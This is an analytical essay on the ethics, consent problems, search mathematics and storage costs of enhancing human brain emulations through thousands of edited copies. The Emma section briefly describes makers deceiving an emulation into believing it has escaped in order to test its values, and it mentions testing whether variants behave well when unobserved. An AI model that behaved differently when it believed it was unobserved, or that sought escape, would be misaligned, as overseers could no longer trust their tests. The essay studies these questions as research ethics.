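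Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that "something like the three Rs" of animal research should perhaps guide work on some digital minds:

- Replacement: prefer methods that do not use animals.
- Reduction: get comparable information from fewer animals.
- Refinement: minimise pain and distress, and improve the animals' welfare.

In the United Kingdom, projects on living vertebrates also need a licence, and every application includes an assessment of harms and benefits. The researchers and their institution need licences too. Bostrom warns that digital minds may differ from animals in ways that call for different rules.

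The three Rs would not by themselves slow enhancement much. Reduction requires smaller experiments only if they provide comparable information, so it would not limit a program to ten variants if testing 1,000 would reveal more. Replacement depends on how well surrogates (models unlikely to have experiences) can predict the effects of an edit. Licensing would take time, but one licence could cover many rounds.

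Refinement might save computing power. Suppose the staff pause 900 of the 1,000 variants in a round after one subjective day because they are visibly ill or distressed, and run the other 100 for the full 30 days. The round then takes 3,900 subjective days of computing instead of 30,000, so the same hardware could test more than seven times as many edits. An unrestricted program would probably also stop its obvious failures early to save computing power. Both programs would miss edits that are unpleasant at first but useful later.

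Preventing suffering could be harder than stopping the obvious failures. Bradley and Saad argue that disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably impair its ability to function. If so, a variant without pain would be a poor guide to how an edit affects a normal brain. Painkillers would also do little for someone who was confused or depressed. Monitoring might miss such distress, because edits could put a brain into states that neuroscience cannot interpret. Bradley and Saad add that developers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not they prevent the suffering itself.

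The three Rs are not enough when the subjects are emulated people, because the rules for animal research let scientists kill their subjects. Sandberg's principle leads to a stricter rule. In a passage reproduced in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he writes that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to an equivalent emulation. A research program that followed his principle could use the three Rs to make its experiments more humane, but it would still need its subjects' consent.

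### Whether the consent would be valid

Researchers normally have to make sure that human volunteers understand what they are agreeing to and can stop at any time. Copying and editing emulated minds makes both conditions harder to meet.

One respondent to the biostasis survey argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. The same should be true of a willing subject's copy, at least at first. But if the staff make 1,000 copies, 1,001 people will remember agreeing, and only the original will be able to go home. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would have to settle whether an agreement still binds both people after one party is copied.

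Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that creating an emulation makes it extremely vulnerable without its consent, because it does not exist yet when the decision is made. An airline passenger also depends on other people for her safety, but she chose to board. A follower of Parfit could reply that the copy did consent, as the original, before the copying. On this view the original's consent carries some weight, although it may carry less as the copy's experiences diverge from the original's.

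The moderate limits avoid the dispute by requiring staff to ask every copy again. This need not take long, and fresh copies of one person will mostly give the same answer. But if a copy refuses, the staff can pause it, reload the snapshot and try more persuasive explanations until a copy agrees. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one yes 99.4% of the time. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological weaknesses and refine ways to exploit them. One safeguard would be to treat a single informed refusal as a refusal by every copy from the same snapshot.

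An impaired variant may be unable to withdraw. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg said that an emulation might have rights but still have a life not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes. Even a lucid variant cannot leave the laboratory, because the staff control the machine it runs on. Chomanski thinks that protecting such vulnerable beings depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics. For an enhancement program, this could mean giving someone outside the laboratory the power to pause a run.

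The subject could also decide beforehand which symptoms should end a test, and an unedited copy of her could review the results. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes after observing their effects. If the copy ran at ten times biological speed and spent a subjective week on the review, this would add about 17 hours to a three-day round and slow the program by 23%.

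The reviewer might still disagree with the variant. A variant who has lost much of her memory but feels content may not want to go back. Pausing her instead of deleting her leaves the question open.

Consent is especially doubtful when an edit affects the willingness to give it. An edit that made someone more trusting might produce a variant who agreed to anything. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people may be unwilling to reverse a change to their motives because they would judge the reversal by their new motives. A research program that can build only on variants who agree to continue will also tend to select for agreeableness in every round, even if nobody intends it. Shulman expected that experiments on education could strengthen emulations' willingness to sacrifice themselves.

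To guard against this, the program could require approval from a version of the subject that has not had the edit. This safeguard is strongest in the early rounds, because after 50 rounds the original subject might be deciding on behalf of someone she could barely understand.

### Emma and the case for waiting

Bradley and Saad examine these problems through their fictional emulation, Emma. She is a composite based on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and at first her thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think clearly, her makers test her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again.

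Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which her makers plausibly wrong her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. The makers would have to avoid or justify all ten, and show that they had not overlooked other serious wrongs, including harms that humans cannot undergo or imagine.

The argument is about alignment, the effort to give an AI system goals that are safe for humanity, but most of it also applies to enhancement. An enhancement program also creates people for its own purposes, destroys the failures and causes suffering. It monitors its subjects closely, profits from their work, confines them to its machines and may give them no say in the rules. A volunteer could agree to some of this, such as close monitoring or confinement for a fixed period.

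Deception is less central to enhancement research, since a memory test works even when the subject knows it is a test. Brainwashing is a risk mainly when edits alter beliefs or values. Bradley and Saad consider choosing which of someone else's abilities to enhance much the same wrong as stunting them, but that objection would not apply if the subject made the choice herself.

A volunteer is also better placed than Emma to give consent. Emma's makers shape her mind before she can agree to anything, and they have to deceive her so thoroughly that informed consent seems impossible. Researchers who start with a working emulation of a competent adult can explain the first edit and ask for consent. Bradley and Saad would still demand strong evidence that the consent was informed, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger, because the procedure is not mainly for the subject's benefit.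 They also note that consent at one stage does not guarantee consent after the subject's psychology has changed. If researchers want to test whether an enhanced variant would behave well when unobserved, they may still have to deceive it.

They find other remedies incomplete. Backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction but create more people who could later be wrongfully destroyed. Payment is better than nothing, but hardly fair if the worker has no other options and can't readily use the money. Pleasant experiences might partly make up for a person's own suffering, but not for someone else's. This objection is serious for enhancement because the variant that benefits is usually not one of those that suffered. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, and an enhancement program could do the same for its stored variants.

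Bradley and Saad think Emma's treatment would need justification even if there were only a 1% chance that emulations have moral interests. At that probability, the expected number of people in a round of 1,000 variants would be ten.

They conclude that developers should delay such systems until someone resolves the ethical issues. They do not say that resolving them is impossible or even unlikely. They tentatively suggest a global moratorium or, if that is unrealistic, narrower bans, research on consciousness and moral interests, legal protections, and taxes. One version of the tax would rise with both the strength of the evidence that a system has moral interests and the severity of its treatment. This tax would make a program more expensive but would not require a delay.

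A moratorium would make the speed gap depend on a wait of unknown length. If the ethical work takes E years from now and the first suitable emulations would otherwise arrive in B years, the wait is E − B, or zero if the ethical work finishes first. Suppose that emulations could arrive in 30 years and that either program would need five years to reach its goal once it started. If the ethical work takes 25 years, there is no gap. If it takes 40, the restrained program reaches its goal 15 years after emulations could have arrived, instead of five, so the gap is 3. If it takes 80, the gap is 11. If nobody ever resolves the issues, the restrained program never starts.

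Some of the work can begin now, although *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?* describes efforts to define and test for signs of moral status as being in their "early days". But Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone would probably not settle whether software can suffer, and that researchers would have to build a human emulation and ask it. If he is right, a ban on building emulations until that question is answered could last forever.

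### Which freedoms consent would restore

If the issues were resolved and subjects could give valid consent, the effect on the speed of research would depend on why each limit exists. Consent can lift limits that protect people's choices, but not those that exist to prevent suffering or exploitation regardless of what the subjects want.

Under the light limits, consent would let the program delete failed variants instead of storing them. The program would then differ from an unrestricted one mainly in having to find volunteers.

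Under the moderate limits, consent could also make deletion permissible, at least for variants who agreed to it before their edits and did not later object. When useful edits are rare, the cap of ten variants slows the search far more than the restriction on deletion does. Having 1,000 willing copies would remove the reason for the cap if its purpose is to avoid imposing risks on unwilling people, but not if its purpose is to limit total suffering or prevent a compliant underclass.

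The strict limits require consent but also forbid edits that researchers do not expect to benefit the subject. Ordinary medical research is more permissive and lets healthy volunteers test drugs they do not need. If emulated volunteers could accept similar risks, the program could make some blind edits again. If they could also waive the rule of one subject at a time, it could run variants in parallel. More dangerous edits would raise the question, which Sandberg left open in his Live Science interview, of whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, though he noted that ideas about acceptable risk have changed before.

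## How much speed thousands of parallel variants add

If consent does not lift the cap of ten variants per round, the restrained program runs a hundredth as many trials as a program that tests 1,000 variants per round. The cap could reduce its speed by anywhere from about half to nearly all, depending on how often edits help and how large the rare successes are.

To isolate the effect of the number of variants, this comparison assumes that both programs take equally long per round. If the restrained program ran its fewer copies faster, every gap below would be narrower. The comparison also assumes that each variant carries a different edit, that tests measure each edit's effect exactly, and that edits have the same range of effects in every round. The staff build the next round on the best variant, or on the original if no variant beat it. The speed gap is then the unrestricted program's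 average gain per round divided by the restrained program's.

### Four distributions of effects

In the mildest of the four cases, the effects of edits follow a bell curve centred on no change. Half of all edits help, most effects are small, and very large ones are extremely rare. Ten trials will almost always include an edit that helps, and another 990 will mostly produce similar edits.

The expected gain follows from F(x), the share of edits whose effect is x or less. The chance that none of N edits does better than x is F(x)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − F(x)^N. Adding up that chance over all improvements above zero gives the expected gain:

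G(N) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(x)^N] dx

If the edits' effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten gains 1.54 standard deviations on average and the best of 1,000 gains 3.24, or 2.1 times as much. The ratio would be smaller still if effects had a firm upper limit. If they were spread evenly between a fixed harm and an equal benefit, the best of ten would already be close to the limit, and the best of 1,000 would gain only 1.2 times as much.

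Large rounds have a greater advantage if most edits do harm, as Shulman assumes. If the same bell curve is shifted down so that the average edit makes the variant two standard deviations worse, only one edit in 44 helps. A round of ten contains a helpful edit about a fifth of the time, while a round of 1,000 contains about 23, and the staff can pick the best. The same formula gives expected gains of 0.08 and 1.24 standard deviations, a ratio of about 15. The ratio is very sensitive to the average harm, and it exceeds 70 when that harm is three standard deviations.

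The third case has a power-law tail, so huge effects are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. With an exponent of 2, the share of edits whose effect exceeds x is 1/x², for x of at least 1, so an effect twice as large is a quarter as common. Extra trials remain worthwhile because a larger round may always find something far better than the best so far. The best of ten averages 5.7 times the smallest effect in the tail, and the best of 1,000 averages 56 times, so the gap is about 10. For other exponents a, the gap is roughly 100^(1/a), which is 4.6 for an exponent of 3 and 22 for an exponent of 1.5. These figures assume that every edit belongs to the tail. If 99 in 100 edits do nothing and the other one follows the power law, the gap for an exponent of 2 rises to about 29, because most rounds of ten then find nothing.

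In the last case, one edit in 10,000 works and the rest do nothing. There is no second-best edit to settle for, so the program has to keep looking, and the number of trials per round matters almost in full. If a share p of edits work, the expected number of rounds until the first success is

1 / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

This gives about 1,000 rounds for the capped program and 10.5 for the other, a gap of 95.

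| Effects of edits | Ten variants | 1,000 variants | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on no change | gain of 1.54 | gain of 3.24 | 2.1 |
| Bell curve, average edit harms by two standard deviations | gain of 0.08 | gain of 1.24 | 15 |
| Power-law tail, exponent 2 | gain of 5.7 | gain of 56 | 10 |
| One in 10,000 works | 1,000 rounds | 10.5 rounds | 95 |

The last case also describes edits that work only in pairs. A list of 1,000 edits contains 499,500 pairs. If exactly one pair helps and theory can't predict which, a program that tests 1,000 pairs a round will find it after about 250 rounds on average. At three days a round, this takes two years, compared with 205 years for the capped program.

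The cases also differ in how many people are put at risk for each unit of progress. Under the bell curve centred on no change, small rounds yield 47 times as much improvement per variant as large ones. When one edit in 10,000 works, both programs run about 10,000 variants for each success, so the cap spreads the failed edits over more time but prevents hardly any of them.

### Keeping more than the winner

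The gains in the table assume that the staff keep only the best variant. They may be able to do better by combining several variants if these were made by edits rather than by training.

If the effects of edits simply added up, a program could keep every edit that helped, and its gain would be proportional to the number it tested. Under the centred bell curve, the capped program's ten trials would yield a total of 4 standard deviations and the unrestricted program's 1,000 would yield 399, about 100 times as much, in what looked like the mildest case. If edits began to interfere with one another when a brain carried more than ten, the unrestricted program would gain about 26 from its ten best, between six and seven times the capped program's 4. The twofold figure therefore holds only if helpful edits are common and don't combine.

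### A published example from embryo selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom worked through a case of the centred bell curve by estimating how much a child's expected IQ would rise if parents could test several embryos and implant the most promising one. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples, assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 points among each couple's potential children. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained an average of 11.5 points over choosing at random.

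That is 1.54 times 7.5, as expected from a bell curve. The same arithmetic gives 18.8 points for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000, so the first ten embryos provide nearly half the gain from 1,000. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, explains why the returns diminish. After 1,000 samples, the next has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being the best so far, and if it is, the improvement is usually tiny.

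Repeated selection could add far more than a single round. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible future technique in which a laboratory selects embryos, turns their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, crosses these to make new embryos, and selects again. Choosing one embryo in ten for ten generations would take only 100 embryos and, if the spread of scores never shrank, would add 115 points, six times as much as a single choice from 100. According to their abstract, selection on its own would probably not have drastic effects over 50 years, but large effects could accumulate over generations. The abstract is reproduced in *New Paper* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman was a research fellow. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations.

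The spread would shrink as the best genetic variants became universal, and the same could happen to an enhancement program that used up its easy edits. But when comparing programs, the number of rounds matters more than the number of variants in each. If a capped program and its rival both complete ten rounds in the same time, the capped program still gets almost half as far under the centred bell curve. If it completed only one round in that time, it would be far behind no matter how the effects were distributed.

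The 11.5 points also depend on a perfect test. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 points using the common genetic markers it considers, and about 3 points using the best predictor available in 2016. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points, assuming an ideal predictor built from genetic association studies.

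### Unreliable tests

A laboratory that tests variants has the same problem, because a memory test after a subjective month only imperfectly predicts how good a researcher the variant will be. Let r be the correlation between an edit's test score and its true effect. Under the centred bell curve, the top scorer's true gain is r times the gain from a perfect test. With r at 0.5, the best of ten gains 0.77 and the best of 1,000 gains 1.62. The ratio between them is still 2.1, but the quality of the test now matters about as much as the cap. A restrained program with a perfect test would gain 1.54 per round, almost as much as an unrestricted program with r at 0.5.

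Bad tests do more damage when most edits are harmful. Suppose again that the average edit harms by two standard deviations and that r is 0.5. A program that simply adopted the top scorer of 1,000 would worsen its template by 0.38 standard deviations per round. Careful staff would accept an edit only if its score made benefit more likely than harm. That requires a score four standard deviations above average, which about one edit in 32,000 achieves. The expected gain per round falls from 1.24 to 0.0035 in the unrestricted program, and to nearly nothing in the capped one. The ratio between their gains rises to 99, although neither program makes much progress. With r at 0.8, the gains are 0.59 and 0.016, and the ratio is 38.

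Testing each edit on ten copies can reduce random error, but it limits the capped program to one edit per round and its rival to 100. Under the centred bell curve, a single edit gains 0.40 on average if the staff discard it whenever it does harm, while the best of 100 gains 2.51. The rival's gain per round is then 6.3 times as large, instead of 2.1 times. This is a reason to expect the cap to slow progress more than the basic bell curve suggests, since diminishing returns have barely set in at one edit per round.

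Testing more copies does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, studied this problem in drug discovery, where chemists use laboratory models of a disease to screen huge numbers of compounds. They distinguish a test's reliability, which is whether it gives the same answer twice, from its predictive validity, which is how well its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters. In their mathematical model, raising predictive validity, measured as a correlation, by 0.1 often improved decisions more than screening ten times as many compounds. When validity was very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more compounds hardly helped.

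The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while over part of that period the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the field used up its most valid disease models, because a good model tends to lead to a good treatment, after which the model is no longer needed. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but the history shows that a vast increase in trials can coincide with slower progress.

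### What theory says about parallel search

Computer scientists have studied similar questions with evolutionary algorithms, programs that copy a candidate solution, alter each copy at random and keep the best. In a standard test problem, the algorithm must turn on every switch in a row of n, and the only feedback it gets is the number that are on.

*Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) proves a limit on how fast any algorithm from a broad class can solve this problem. If it tests λ copies in each round, the total number of tests is at least of the order of

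λn / ln λ + n ln n

Dividing the formula by λ, the number of copies per round, gives the number of rounds. When λ is small, the second term dominates, and doubling the copies halves the time. Above a cut-off, the first term dominates and extra copies are mostly wasted. The formula omits constant factors, but if they are set to one, the cut-off for 1,000 switches is around 20 copies. Ten copies per round would need some 1,100 rounds and 1,000 copies about 150, so using 100 times as many copies would cut the number of rounds by a factor of about seven.

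The gap also changes during the search. Suppose each copy flips one switch at random. At the start, when half the switches are off, half of all flips help, and ten copies are practically as good as 1,000. When only one switch is still off, one flip in 1,000 helps. Ten copies then need about 100 rounds to find it, more than 60 times as many as the roughly 1.6 rounds that 1,000 copies need. An enhancement program might follow the same course if it found the common improvements first. Anyone judging by its early progress would then underestimate how much the cap would slow it later.

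This suggests adjusting the number of variants as the search goes on. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) offers the intuition that the number should be inversely proportional to the chance that each one succeeds. Nobody knows this chance in advance, but Lässig and Sudholt (2011), in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, analysed a rule that does not require it. The algorithm starts with one variant and doubles the number after every round that brings no improvement. After a success, one version of the rule returns to a single variant and another halves the number. They proved that both versions come close to the best possible parallel speed, and that the upper bounds on the total number of tests are no worse than those for testing one variant at a time.

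If one edit in 100 is useful, a program that doubles its number of variants after each failed round finds one after 6.4 rounds and 144 variants on average. With a fixed cap of ten per round, it takes 10.5 rounds and 105 variants. A round of 1,000 almost certainly succeeds at once, but it puts 1,000 people at risk. Compared with the cap of ten, a review board that allowed doubling would cut the time by almost 40% but use almost 40% more variants. If the purpose of the cap is to limit the total number of people harmed, doubling may be a better rule.

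### How many rounds a search needs

The capped program's one advantage is that researchers can learn from every ten trials before choosing the next ten. How much this helps depends on what they are looking for.

Suppose the staff have a fixed list of 1,000 edits and want to find the best one with noisy tests. They could try each edit on one copy, drop the worse half, try the remaining 500 on two copies each, and continue until one edit is left. This would take about ten rounds of 1,000 copies, or 10,000 in total, with the last two edits tested on about 500 copies each in the final round. Testing every edit on 500 copies in a single round would take 500,000, so a few chances to adapt greatly reduce the number of copies needed.

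More chances to reconsider add little. *Differentially Private Best-Arm Identification* (2024) studies methods for picking the best of K options that test each option in growing batches and use the results only when a batch is complete. Such a method stops to reconsider at most K log₂ T times on average, where T is the expected total number of tests. Putting all the options on one schedule removes the factor K, so an expected 100,000 tests would require at most about 17 stops on average, but this version performed worse in experiments.

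For this kind of search, the capped program gains almost nothing from being able to reconsider after every ten trials. It has to run the same 10,000 trials in 1,000 rounds instead of ten, so it takes close to 100 times as long. In Shulman's breeding scheme, by contrast, the number of generations limits both programs, and extra variants help only by making each generation's winner better.

### Evidence on changes to brains

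Nobody knows which distribution fits edits to a human brain. The closest biological evidence comes from experiments that silence genes in fruit flies and test their memory. The flies smell two odours, one paired with an electric shock, and later choose between them in a T-shaped maze. *Nitric oxide‐soluble guanylyl cyclase pathway as a contributor to age‐related memory impairment* summarises a large screen of this type by Walkinshaw and colleagues. More than 500 genes impaired memory when silenced, and 42 improved it.

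Harm was therefore about 12 times as common as benefit, which supports Shulman's premise, but improvements were not extremely rare. Flies have about 14,000 genes, many of which would have no clear effect on memory, so the share that improves memory when silenced is between 0.3% and 8%. If edits to an emulation were helpful about as often and the program needed one useful edit at a time, the cap would slow the program by a factor of 1.8 to 32.

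The fly experiments also show how hard it is to recognise an improvement. *Dopamine neuron specific RNA-sequencing reveals Neprilysin 1 acts downstream of the cohesin* describes a deliberately loose first screen, which flagged any gene that changed memory scores by more than 25%, leaving later experiments to remove the false positives. Real effects can also be hard to confirm. In *miR-92a Suppresses Mushroom Body-Dependent Memory Consolidation in Drosophila*, an initial screen suggested that suppressing a small regulatory molecule improved memory, but further tests did not consistently show this. The improvement became clear only when the researchers doubled the intervention.

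These screens count helpful changes but give little evidence about whether a few are enormously helpful, which would distinguish a power law from a bell curve. Silencing a gene throughout a fly's nervous system is also a cruder change than many of the edits a laboratory could make to an emulation.

Artificial neural networks provide more data, though they are a looser analogy. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a small random number to every connection strength in a language model, repeated this hundreds or thousands of times, and tested each altered model. In the smallest model, with half a billion connection strengths, none of 500 random edits matched or beat the original on a set of school mathematics problems. In the largest, with 32 billion, 64% did. On a number puzzle, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

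If emulated brains resembled the larger models, ten variants would nearly always include a good one. Gan and Isola also found that each tenfold increase in the number of edits tried improved performance on the puzzle by about the same amount, until performance levelled off. If the effects of edits had an exponential tail, which produces this logarithmic growth, the best of 1,000 edits would gain 2.6 times as much as the best of ten.

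However, much of the improvement was superficial. When Gan and Isola combined the 50 best variants of one model by majority vote, corrected answer formats accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the gain on the mathematics problems, and newly solved problems for 12.3. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then added a random bias to the network's output scores without changing the network itself. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as editing the whole network. They conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can produce the gains without any edits to the network. For emulations, the equivalent would be to ask many copies of one person and take the most common answer, which wouldn't enhance any of them.

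The hit rate also depends heavily on the ability being improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on 18 models with 300 random edits at each of several sizes, and retested the 20 best on new problems. It found edits that truly improved school mathematics in 12 of the models, but none in any model for the three behaviours that only a very narrow range of settings can produce. A single emulation might likewise have some abilities that almost any search could improve and others that 1,000 variants a round would rarely improve.

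Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect at them, and random edits could not improve it. But some random edits made a network trained on many kinds of curve better at lines. In the language models, the edits that most improved performance on one task tended to worsen it on others. These results fit Hanson's argument that evolution has already tried many of the obvious changes to the brain. Random edits may do little to improve abilities that natural selection has long favoured, and more to improve recent specialised skills such as programming, though they may make the mind worse at other things.

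## What it costs to keep failed variants

A program that tests 1,000 variants a round and builds on the best one must decide what to do with the other 999. Shulman thought it had to delete them. It could instead pause and store each one, run it slowly, or run it at full speed. These options differ enormously in cost. Storage is the cheapest, but a variant experiences nothing while it is paused.

### The price of a snapshot

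The size of a snapshot depends on how much detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates that a human brain takes about 8,000 terabytes if the model only has to track when each neuron fires and how strongly it connects to others. Following the electrical activity along each neuron's branches as well raises the estimate to 10,000 terabytes. Adding the concentrations of 100 or so chemicals inside the cells raises it to a million terabytes.

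The calculations below assume that each variant takes 10 petabytes to store. That is probably cautious, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates three to five for a model of similar detail. The microscope images used to build an emulation would take up far more space, about 10^21 bytes, but a new variant needs no new images.

In November 2026, *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) reported a 20-terabyte drive on sale for $549.99, or $27.50 a terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* uses a storage vendor's figures to price a 30-terabyte data-centre drive at $1,216, or about $40.50 a terabyte. At these prices, the drives for one snapshot would cost between $275,000 and $405,000, before servers, electricity or a second copy. Renting the space in Amazon's cheapest cloud archive would cost about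 $120,000 a year.

For 1,000 variants, the drives would cost $275 million to $405 million per round, but running the variants costs far more. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, at $40,000 an hour. A subjective hour costs $40,000 if those chips run the emulation at ordinary speed, and as little as $8,000 if they run it up to five times faster. Storing one snapshot therefore costs as much as running an emulation for 7 to 51 subjective hours. For a variant that lives through a subjective month, storage adds 1% to 7% to the cost of the trial.

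A more detailed emulation would need more storage, but storage would probably be a smaller share of the total cost. In the roadmap's estimates, adding the chemicals multiplies the storage by 100 and the computing by 1,000.

Storage adds proportionally more to the cost of a program that stops its failures early, because the program spends less on running variants but the same amount on storing snapshots. In the humane version of the round described earlier, where the staff pause 900 of the 1,000 variants after one subjective day, storing the snapshots adds between 7% and 54% to the cost of the round.

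Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's AI systems might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on storing them. If keeping the full final state is too expensive, they would accept keeping enough information to reconstruct it exactly. For an emulation, that would be the shared starting snapshot, the edit, the random numbers used and a record of everything the variant saw and heard. Such a record could be much smaller than a snapshot, but recovering the variant would require rerunning the whole month. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so a variant who had spent the month in distress would have to go through it again before anyone could help her.

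Drives also wear out. If the program replaced them every five years and prices halved each time, an endless series of replacements would cost about as much as the first set. Recent prices give little reason to expect such steep declines. Kretzschmar paid $18 a terabyte in 2018 and $12.50 in 2024, but the 2026 price is more than double the 2024 figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Seagate and Western Digital have sold all the data-centre drives they can make through 2027. If prices stayed constant, after ten years of month-long tests, replacement drives would cost 2% to 14% as much as running the tests.

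### Lives at full speed and at reduced speed

A stored variant has no life while it is paused, and giving it one takes up hardware permanently. A machine that can run C emulations at full speed can never support more than C failed variants at that speed. At a fraction s of full speed, the limit rises to C/s. For example, a machine that can run 10,000 emulations at full speed could support ten million failed variants at a thousandth of that speed, but it would then have no capacity left for tests.

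The program would slow down long before it reached that limit. Suppose it uses all its free hardware for tests at ordinary speed, and every variant fails and retires at speed s. Each round then takes up a fraction s of the free capacity, so after k rounds the share still free is

(1 − s)^k

With s at one thousandth, half the capacity is still free after about 693 rounds, or 57 years if each test lasts a month. Running the tests ten times faster does not change this figure, because the machine could then hold only a tenth as many variants at once. Longer tests would extend it, to 693 years if the staff observed every variant for a subjective year.

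Growing hardware also helps. If L is the length of a test in years and g is the continuous annual growth rate of the hardware, the share that the retired variants occupy settles at

(s/L) / (s/L + g)

The 2026 memo cites a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, more than doubling each year. The table assumes month-long tests at ten times ordinary speed.

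| Speed of retired variants | Most variants the machine can keep | Hardware free after 5 years, no growth | Hardware free in the long run, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | C | almost none | 5% |
| A tenth | 10C | 0.2% | 36% |
| A hundredth | 100C | 54% | 85% |
| A thousandth | 1,000C | 94% | 98% |

If the program's hardware grew by only 2% a year, failed variants retired at a thousandth of ordinary speed would eventually occupy 38% of it. Running them at full speed would nearly halt the program, even if its hardware doubled every year.

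Alexander describes slow retirement in his review of Hanson's book. Suppose a year at full speed costs $100 and an emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of full speed, it lives through about one week every twenty years and needs only ten cents a year. Interest of 1% on the $10 covers that indefinitely.

By the same arithmetic, promising each failure a permanent retirement would require a fund equal to the cost of s/r years of full-speed running, where r is the rate of return. In Alexander's example this is a tenth of a year, or 37 days. The fund would therefore cost more than a month-long trial, and a fixed budget would pay for fewer than half as many trials. At a return of 5%, the fund would add about a quarter to the cost of each trial. Slow retirement looks cheaper in the table because the table includes only the cost of hardware used so far, while the fund covers all future years in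 advance.

Slow retirement is also risky because the outside world changes very quickly from the retired emulation's point of view. A subjective decade at that speed spans 10,000 years. Alexander thinks a war would probably destroy the data centre within a few subjective minutes.

### Whether slow running saves money

The C/s limit rests on the assumption that an emulation running half as fast costs half as much. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects this to hold from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. At a millionth of human speed, a subjective minute would take almost two years.

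Slowing an emulation saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slower emulation needs less computing power but just as much memory. Hanson agrees in *Fast Em Bosses* that very slow emulations would cost more per unit of thinking, since someone still has to store their mental state.

On today's chips, running a variant below ordinary speed may save little hardware. In the 2026 memo, an emulation needs 20,000 chips mainly because its three to five petabytes have to fit in the chips' working memory, even when most of the brain is idle. A variant running at a thousandth of the speed would need nearly as many chips. Even if memory made up only a tenth of the cost of a full-speed emulation, a machine built for C full-speed emulations could keep only about 10C slow ones, instead of the 1,000C it could keep if cost fell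 in proportion to speed.

A program could avoid this problem by running retired variants in turns. It would store their snapshots on disks and run each one at full speed for one day in every 1,000. One set of chips could then serve 1,000 of these people, though the program would also need the disks and time to load each snapshot. They would not notice the pauses, but after each one they would find that nearly three years had passed.

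### Whether a permanent pause differs from death

Storing a failed variant avoids the objection to deleting it only if being paused is better for the variant than dying. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively compare becoming an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, which suggests that someone can survive a long gap in experience. But the comparison applies only if the variant is eventually run again. If death is bad because of the life it takes away, a permanent pause is just as bad for the same reason.

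The value of storage therefore depends on the chance of revival. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that bankruptcy, war or neglect destroys the archive, and a 0.5% chance that someone revives a given variant. She then has about a one in three chance of ever waking. A program could improve those odds by setting aside money for revival or committing to a date, but storage without any plan to revive her would offer her very little.

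She might also object to the pause itself. An article in Gizmodo proposes rights for conscious, human-like emulations, starting with the right not to be shut down against one's will. A forced pause violates that right as much as deletion does. The light limits would allow forced pauses because they require consent only from the person copied.

Even so, if people later decide that the program wronged the failed variants it paused, they can restart them and try to make amends.

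### Variants that suffer whenever they run

Some edits might leave a variant in constant distress. Running her slowly would not help, because each subjective hour would be just as bad and the suffering would last longer in calendar time. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that digital minds spend the overwhelming majority of their subjective time in states better than neutral, and no time in states far worse. By that standard, the program should not run her at any speed until it can repair her.

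In the talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether we should terminate an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing or store it indefinitely. The advantage of storage is that the emulation feels nothing, so even if a repair takes a century to find, the delay doesn't add to its suffering.

But storage also leaves her open to harm that deletion would prevent. A thief or a careless successor could restart the snapshot. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could secretly imprison and mistreat digital minds, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. Looking for a repair could also do harm. If researchers had to work by trial and error, they would test repairs on copies of her, and each failure would create another person in distress. Storage is in her interest only if the archive is secure and a repair seems likely without many such trials. If she had asked beforehand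 to be deleted in these circumstances, keeping her would be hard to justify.

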